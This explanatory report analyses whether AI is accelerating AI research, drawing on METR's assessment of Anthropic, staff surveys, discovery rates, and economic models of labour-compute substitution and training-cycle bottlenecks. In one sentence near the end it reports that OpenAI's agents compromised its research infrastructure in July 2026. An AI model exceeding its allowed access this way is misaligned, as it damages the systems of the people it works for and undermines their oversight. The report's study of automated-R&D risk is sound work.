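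### Narrow and broad abilities

In Weco's experiment, the gains carried over from one set of scored optimisation tasks to another. Weather forecasting was a new subject, but the agent still had to change code to raise a score. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the "broad" abilities that determine how useful AI is in the wider economy.

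A self-improvement loop needs only narrow gains to sustain itself. If better algorithms make models better at finding algorithms, efficiency can improve at an accelerating rate even when the same models improve slowly at running a business or advising a patient. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so more training could plausibly make AI better than human researchers at finding algorithms without making it better than people at jobs where good data are scarce.

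Whether broad abilities accelerate too depends on an additional term. If efficiency feeds back on itself with a total elasticity E, they accelerate when

E + s > 1

where s measures how the effect of efficiency on broad abilities changes as efficiency rises. If s is zero, a given percentage gain in efficiency always brings the same percentage gain in broad abilities. If it is negative, each gain in efficiency brings less than the one before. With an E of 1.1, algorithms would improve faster and faster. But if s were −0.2, the sum would be 0.9, and growth in broad abilities would slow down at the same time.

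Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming, and could eventually extend to tasks without such answers. Weco's test can't show whether gains would reach that second group, because each of its four benchmarks has a score to optimise. A more revealing test would be to give an agent that had improved itself on scored tasks work that only experienced people can judge, such as choosing which research project to fund.

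## Is AI already speeding up AI companies' research?

Weco's agents and the other small loops worked to raise a score on modest budgets. AI companies are running the loop at full scale. There is now fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one of them, Anthropic, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Most of the figures companies publish describe how much work AI does or how fast staff feel they are working, and neither measures how quickly the models improve.

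### What the companies report

According to Anthropic's June report, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged stayed level from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024.

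Claude also needs less help than it did. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, it succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging flag in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. However, another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution.

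Anthropic also gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In that test people set the goal. To study judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so the improvement over five months is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't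 show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

OpenAI's most striking figure is the hundredfold growth, mentioned earlier, in the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The growth suggests that OpenAI's managers think the agents are worth the compute, but the figure would be the same if most of the agents' work produced nothing useful.

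### More code is not the same as more research

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they did not speed up the development of the next model by four years.

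Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

How much extra code speeds up research depends on how important coding is. A rough calculation can assume that coding and other work, such as choosing experiments, combine in the same kind of formula that Cotra uses for labour and compute, and that only the amount of coding changes. If coding has a weight of one-half, eight times as much code raises research output 2.8-fold. Output doubles if the weight is one-third and rises by only 23% if it is one-tenth.

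The quality of AI-written code also seems to be improving. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would accept roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different, but it suggests rapid improvement. Many of Anthropic's staff likewise thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

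### Can people tell how much faster they are?

Asking researchers about their own speed avoids the problem of counting code, but people can badly misjudge it. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI on some tasks but not others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

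That trial was small, with 16 developers (METR, 2025), and its result is now out of date. Data from a larger follow-up suggest that newer models do speed developers up (METR, February 2026). But by then the method had become unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The people and tasks that benefited most from AI were therefore likely to drop out of the comparison, which would make the measured speed-up too small.

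The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used was the median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the company for leaving out basic details, such as the question's wording and how long people spent answering. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report, citing its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

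The more recent figure of about twelvefold, from October, is even less reliable. It is an average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Even a perfect survey of how much faster researchers work would not measure how much faster research progresses. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day must still wait for the training run, and the idea may fail. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Faster coding could plausibly speed up research this way, but the additional ideas may be worse on average than the ones people used to select.

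### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI makes research more productive, discoveries should come faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) used public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the pace of discovery had changed since about January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

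The change is largest in cybersecurity:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026, up to the date shown | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

AI probably explains much of the rise in reported vulnerabilities in cURL and OpenSSL, where most of the additional reports credit AI or a company that uses it. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's do, though finders don't have to mention the tools they used. The counts may also overstate the gain in useful discoveries. The number of more serious vulnerabilities has generally risen less, and so has the number that attackers are known to have exploited, although exploitation can come months or years after discovery.

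Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but METR found this harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though this is a poor measure of their value. On five established lists of open problems, METR counted three AI-assisted solutions in 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and called this weak evidence. Patel later reported that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, which strengthens the case for acceleration in mathematics.

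METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven public records of progress in algorithms, the area closest to AI research. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 points a year in playing strength since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI has made five credited contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the total progress, though contestants may also have used AI without saying so. Progress in that contest has been steady since September 2025, after eight slow months. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time by about 23%, which is not an unusually large step for that contest.

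These results seem to conflict with Claude's 52-fold speed-up of training code. One likely reason is that Anthropic's test starts from code with a lot of room for improvement, whereas contestants have spent years removing the obvious inefficiencies from the public records. Leading AI companies also start from heavily optimised code, so the contests may be the better guide to how much AI can improve it.

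However, companies have good reasons to keep their best algorithms secret. They may also spend far more on AI agents than contestants do, and Anthropic limits how much the public version of its Fable 5 model helps develop leading language models. The public records are therefore evidence against a large speed-up in algorithm research everywhere, but only weak evidence about what happens inside a company.

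### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR's November assessment, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

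The team saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and dated each model by when most employees could start using it. This matters because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one, and not everyone on its team shared the main judgement.

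The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). A technical note, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it combines scores from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Item response theory, a statistical method, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models can have comparable scores even if they were tested on different benchmarks. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

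METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic's models gained almost as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumption about how difficulty is distributed among tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

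When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the combined figure would be the misleading one. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

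METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree on the share.

AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described early "signs of life" that it could do so soon. So for now, most of the speed-up comes from AI helping people. This fits Anthropic's account, in which staff choose the direction and Claude does more and more of the execution.

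### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says this information could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check.

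The benchmark estimate is public, but the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are largely hidden, so outsiders must trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, and did so before METR had reached any conclusion.

Anthropic's earlier statements show how much a redaction can change a reader's impression. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

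Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a threshold. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when its progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly explain the difference. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

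### Other possible causes

Some of the increase may come from the comparison period. Anthropic progressed rather slowly for part of the time before late 2025, so even an ordinary year afterwards would look fast. The lower ratio for all developers fits this explanation.

Across the industry, however, progress sped up shortly after METR's baseline period began. Epoch AI, which maintains the public index, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The recent acceleration is in addition to that earlier one.

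The earlier acceleration also shows that the pace of progress can nearly double without AI doing much of the research. It happened around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared and companies were increasing their use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared straight lines with several kinds of accelerating curve and found that progress had sped up around this time on three of four measures of capability.

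A similar change in training methods could have contributed again. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the length of tasks AI models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth largely to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute rises from 1% to 32%, the share doubles five times, on top of any growth in total compute, but it can then double only once more.

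METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It could check this against figures on the compute used in each kind of training. Extra compute for experiments could still have contributed, and Tadepalli thinks it explains much of the change.

One very large or unusually good model could also have produced a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public data allow this interpretation, because released models show a step at Mythos Preview and otherwise roughly the old pace. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in that model to human research and said AI had helped little. But the best public evidence for a lasting change of pace is that the unreleased models METR saw kept improving quickly afterwards. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

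Some of the speed-up may also come from the company's ordinary growth. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause only later.

The index itself may be misleading, because Anthropic's models now answer nearly everything correctly on many of the benchmarks. In the simplest form of item response theory, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

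ability − difficulty = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Under this formula, an improvement from 98% to 99% adds as much ability as one from 50% to 67%. A few badly written questions or wrong answer keys can therefore change a top model's ability score a lot. The error could go either way, since flawed questions might also keep a better model from reaching 99%. This is one reason the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about difficulty.

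High scores on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to research ability. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but says it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks but more slowly at choosing experiments, the effect on the next cycle will be smaller than the index suggests.

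The evidence makes a moderate speed-up at Anthropic more likely than not, and AI is probably an important cause. Public evidence gives much weaker support for the 80% share. These figures also don't show that other companies have sped up by the same amount.

### A faster pace or a rising one

If AI gave each researcher a fixed amount of help, the pace of progress could double and then stay at that rate. The loop amplifies its gains only if better models keep raising the rate.

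METR's ratio can't distinguish a one-time jump from a steady acceleration, because it compares the slopes of two straight lines. Suppose progress jumped to 1.9 times the old pace in October 2025 and stayed there, or instead rose steadily from the old pace to 2.8 times that pace over the following year. The average over the year is 1.9 times the old pace in both cases. The two paths would never differ by more than about three months' worth of progress at the old pace during that year, which would be hard to see with a handful of models and uncertain scores.

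The two paths would separate clearly in the following year, when the steady one would again average 1.9 times the old pace and the rising one would average 3.7 times. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration during that year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

The rise in the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 is weak evidence, since both values lie well within METR's confidence interval. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 9% per index point suggested that the loop was still below the threshold, but it predates METR's assessment and is based on one of the staff surveys described above.

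Even if the pace clearly kept rising, that would not be enough to show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because some of the rise could come from the people Anthropic is still hiring and the chips it is still adding.

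## Can more research labour make up for limited computing power?

If Anthropic stopped hiring people and buying chips, AI labour would be the only research input that could still grow. Whether progress could keep accelerating would then depend on how far extra labour can speed up research without more computing power.

### A queue for experiments

AI researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they test it, and tests use compute. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a company with 2,000 researchers could devote half that much to experiments, each researcher could spend $10 million a year.

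Now suppose AI researchers join the human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to run the equivalent of about 20 million top human researchers. The estimate divides the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI can generate a day by the 500,000 or so that one day of research is assumed to take. It could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. If 20 million researchers shared the same $20 billion, each would have $1,000 a year, and most would spend their time waiting for computing time.

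Researchers could plan better experiments while they wait for computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the sceptic's answer, which is that planning helps only until the experiments are as good as they can be. After that, each new idea still takes more experiments to find than the last, so progress slows if compute is fixed.

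### How easily one input replaces another

Economists make this argument precise with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. A high σ means that the company can easily replace one with the other. A standard formula links σ to research output, here the pace of software progress:

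output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The equal weights are Forethought's assumption. When σ is exactly 1, the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas version that Cotra used. If compute stays fixed at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 10, a σ of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Other values give very different results:

| Substitution | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
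|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |
| Moderate | 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| Poor | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Whenever σ is below 1, there is a ceiling that no number of researchers can break through, however clever they are.

Epoch AI has used this formula to argue against a software-only explosion, in an article that Forethought quotes. It took a σ of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing. That value puts the ceiling at about five times the current pace, and Epoch AI concluded that an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but a simple calculation gives a similar one. At a σ of 0.7, 1% more labour initially adds 0.5% to output, but only 0.27% once labour has grown tenfold. If the return to research labour starts at 1.39, the central estimate of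 Chan and colleagues, it drops below 1 when labour has grown about fourfold. With research fully automated, labour grows in step with efficiency, so acceleration would end after about a fourfold gain in efficiency.

The weak point is the value of 0.7 for σ, which comes from manufacturing. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Forethought adds that economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that ratio by thousands. This is a good reason to distrust any value of σ, including 1 as well as the manufacturing figure.

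### Two readings of the same spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' own behaviour. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so they could look at how the companies responded:

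ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute very easily.

But the largest models were growing over this period, so an experiment that was big enough to be informative in 2016 may be far too small now. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, not just compute. They measured the supply of these experiments as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

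The two versions give opposite results because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. A unit of compute got cheaper and companies spent a larger share of their money on compute, which suggests that they were replacing labour with it. The price of a frontier-sized experiment, however, rose even faster than the cost of staff. Since companies still spent a growing share on compute, they probably couldn't replace it with labour.

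The choice between the versions matters because, if σ is below 1, fixed compute prevents explosive growth unless ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, an explosion wouldn't need AI researchers, but Whitfill and Wu find that exception implausible.

The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was constant, getting its value wrong does no harm. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one for frontier experiments, which in effect assumes that the number of such experiments never changed. The estimate from raw compute also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively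 similar, but only the lower estimate implies a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu urge caution because it isn't clear which version is right and the data come from only four companies. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. The best test would be for a company to randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute its teams get, but this would be expensive. Varying only AI labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

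### How companies divide their compute

Companies already use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest went to trial runs of various sizes, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released.

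These figures are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the actual computation is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail or wait for one another. The estimates for the Chinese companies also depend on rough assumptions about chip prices and how efficiently each company used its chips. Still, all three companies spent far more on exploration than on the models they released, which suggests they find experiments very valuable.

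Cancelling final training runs would also free little compute for other research. If OpenAI had cancelled all of them in 2024, its budget for other research would have grown by only about 11%. Taking chips away from customers would free more, but the company would lose revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so redirecting all the customer compute would have increased its research budget by about two-thirds. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to get more out of each experiment.

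### Smaller experiments

Forethought thinks extra researchers have more ways to make up for a lack of computing power than extra factory workers have to make up for a lack of machines. The most important is to test ideas on small models and predict how they will work on large ones.

Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas, ten of which would help at full size. Testing them all at full size takes 1,000 runs. Testing them all at a thousandth of that size takes as much compute as one full-size run. If these small trials pass nine of the ten good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, about 59 ideas still need a full-size test, so the total compute drops from 1,000 full-size runs to the equivalent of about 60. If AI researchers then design better trials that still pass nine good ideas but only 1% of the bad ones, the total drops to about 20, which is 98% less compute than testing every idea at full size.

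Substituting research labour for computing power works only if small trials are a good guide to large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research could improve these predictions. But the results of Anthropic's agents did not transfer cleanly to full size, and many algorithms mainly help large training runs.

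Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of the second problem. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the company's compute. At that limit, even a perfect AI researcher could make no further progress until the company got more compute. But past algorithms may favour large scale simply because companies expected to keep scaling and had no reason to look for methods that suit a fixed amount of compute. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for such methods.

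The past ten years give some support to the optimists. Forethought notes that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. Algorithmic progress did not slow down. Sceptics could reply that rapid growth in the number of researchers hid the effect of having fewer experiments. However, extra researchers could hide it only by making up for the missing experiments, which would be impossible if σ were close to zero.

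### Better experiments and less waste

AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. If one experiment in 20 currently leads to an improvement, raising the success rate to one in ten would yield twice as many improvements from the same compute. The gain could reach at most twentyfold, if every experiment succeeded. Claude is getting better at choosing experiments, judging by Anthropic's test of research judgement. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning is still a minimal part of what the company's coding agents do, so companies have barely begun to use AI this way.

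Estimates of σ from other industries may miss this benefit because they count extra workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers imagined that everyone in the field was as good as the best employee rather than the median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence for the exact number, but a more capable AI researcher probably saves more compute than another copy of an ordinary one.

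More efficient code is the least speculative of these replies. For Z.ai and MiniMax, Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training used only 15–35% of the chips' peak speed. On that assumption, perfect code would train models roughly three to seven times as fast on the same chips. Experiments probably waste more of the chips' capacity, and AI labour already recovers some of it. Staff at OpenAI say agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that ran sessions to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one ended its sessions.

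As with kernels, though, a company can eliminate this waste only once. If it uses the savings to train larger models, its experiments have to grow as well. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage, because they increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same factor.

Forethought's last reply is that some improvements, such as better scaffolds, need no large experiments. This is true, but Weco's experiments showed that testing new scaffolds can still be expensive.

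### Where this leaves the estimate

Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. The lower value puts the ceiling at 32 times today's pace, and Forethought argues that within this range compute would hardly matter in the early stages of an explosion. By the formula, however, a thousand times the labour raises output 32-fold at a σ of 1 but only tenfold at 0.83. At 0.83, a return to research labour that starts at 1.39 would also fall below 1 once labour had grown about 18-fold, so progress would stop accelerating long before it reached the ceiling.

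This calculation holds the number of useful experiments fixed. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for experiments as fast as they cut the computing power needed to run AI researchers, experiments and research labour grow together and the limit disappears. The dispute is therefore largely about whether experiments on small models are good enough. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed.

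Recent experience at Anthropic offers a rough check. In July, Kwa guessed that the company's overall progress would double once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research guessed about five times. Anthropic had said that doubling would take a speed-up of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what it then observed. That is close to the poor-substitution case in the table above, where 40 times the labour gives 1.95 times the output. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, and staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. If these figures are even roughly right, Anthropic's fortyfold estimate was too pessimistic. But its compute grew at the same time, which may explain some of the doubling.

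### Steps that take calendar time

Even with unlimited compute, a company would have to wait for some parts of the improvement cycle to finish. Published information about how long they take is patchy:

| Step | Known duration | How AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding an experiment | Often a day or two without AI | Agents already do much of this work |
| Trial runs | Not published | Use smaller models, stop failing runs early |
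| Final training run | Three months or more | Write faster code, train for less time, update an existing model |
| Evaluation and safety tests | Not published | Write and mark tests automatically |
| Review of changes | Not published | Let AI check routine changes first |
| Deployment inside the company | Almost immediate | Little left to gain |

Some evaluations are hard to shorten. Testing whether an agent stays reliable over a week of continuous work takes a week. Safety problems can also add time. After OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it.

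Final training is the longest step with a known duration, and it has been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, probably in about 2027, because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. For a fixed release date, the longest run worth doing is

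length in years = 1 ÷ ln(yearly gain in algorithms × yearly gain in hardware)

With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, this gives 8.6 months.

The same reasoning suggests that training time is not a fixed obstacle. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the limit would fall to 4.8 months, and at ten times the pace it would fall to about one month. A one-month run uses a third of the compute of a three-month run on the same chips. But algorithmic progress ordinarily makes up a threefold loss in a year, and at ten times the pace it would do so in little more than a month.

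Companies can also avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving one model through post-training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention this option but say it is unclear how far it can go.

### What one slow step does to the cycle

Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to work that agents can't share, also applies to steps that AI can't speed up. Suppose a cycle takes 150 days and AI can't shorten one-fifth of it, or 30 days. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the cycle takes 30 + 12 = 42 days, so it is 3.6 times as fast. If AI makes everything else a hundred times as fast, the cycle still takes just over 31 days. Because the cycle can't take less than 30 days, it can be at most five times as fast.

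If the slow step were a 90-day training run, the limit would be much lower. Making the other 60 days of work ten times as fast would cut the cycle from 150 days to 96, and even instant research would make it only 1.7 times as fast. Halving the training time instead would save less at first, cutting the cycle to 105 days, but faster research could then make the cycle up to 3.3 times as fast as the original. A company in this position would therefore gain more in the long run by halving its training time than by making its researchers ten times as fast.

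These limits affect how soon one improvement can help produce the next, but they don't restrict how much research a company can do in the meantime. While one model trains, AI researchers can prepare many improvements for its successor, so each cycle could bring a larger gain. But they do that work with the old model's abilities, so, as Burtsev shows, cycle time limits amplification no matter how much research a company does.

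### AI researchers and experiments need the same chips

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers need compute to think as well as to run experiments. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. In total, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but chips that are running agents can't run experiments at the same time.

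*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, leaves to future work the question of how a company should divide a fixed stock of chips between AI researchers and experiments, but the formula above gives a simple answer. In an example that ignores human labour, the best split is initially half and half. The computing power needed to run each AI researcher then falls by a factor of 100, while experiments need as much as before.

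| σ | Best share of chips for AI researchers | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 50 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3 times |

If substitution is easy, the company should move nearly all its chips to AI researchers. If it is poor, the company should move them to experiments instead, because it already has more ideas than it can test. The way companies divide their compute as agents improve is therefore evidence about σ. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute for coding agents is only weak evidence of easy substitution, because the agents also went from doing little useful research to doing a lot, and a company would give chips to newly useful agents even if σ were low. Changes in the agents' share will be more informative once agents are established. If it then falls as they get cheaper, experiments are probably the bottleneck.

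OpenAI's records also show that it can readily move chips between uses. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Customers also compete for the same chips. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

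Competition for chips can weaken mutual optimisation. If the coding agent and the exercise writer in the earlier example had to share chips, each might benefit less from the other's work. Cutting both cross-effects from 0.5 to 0.3 would lower their joint R from 1.1 to 0.9, and the gains would fade. But if the coding agent saves more compute than it uses, for example by making training 10% faster, it frees chips for the exercise writer.

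No leading company has a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Even if research labour substitutes poorly for compute, the ceiling on research output rises in proportion to compute. The self-improvement loop could therefore continue for as long as companies can add chips and the electricity to run them, but the supply of both would determine its speed.

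## How far energy and hardware limit the loop

A shortage of chips or electricity could stop gains from compounding, or it could only limit which improved systems a company can run and how many copies. Burtsev treats these as separate effects. In the model, a company can deploy a system only when its infrastructure supplies the computing power required for that system's level of ability. If software research gets ahead of construction, the company knows how to build a system that it can't yet run, but the reproduction number at any given level of ability stays the same.

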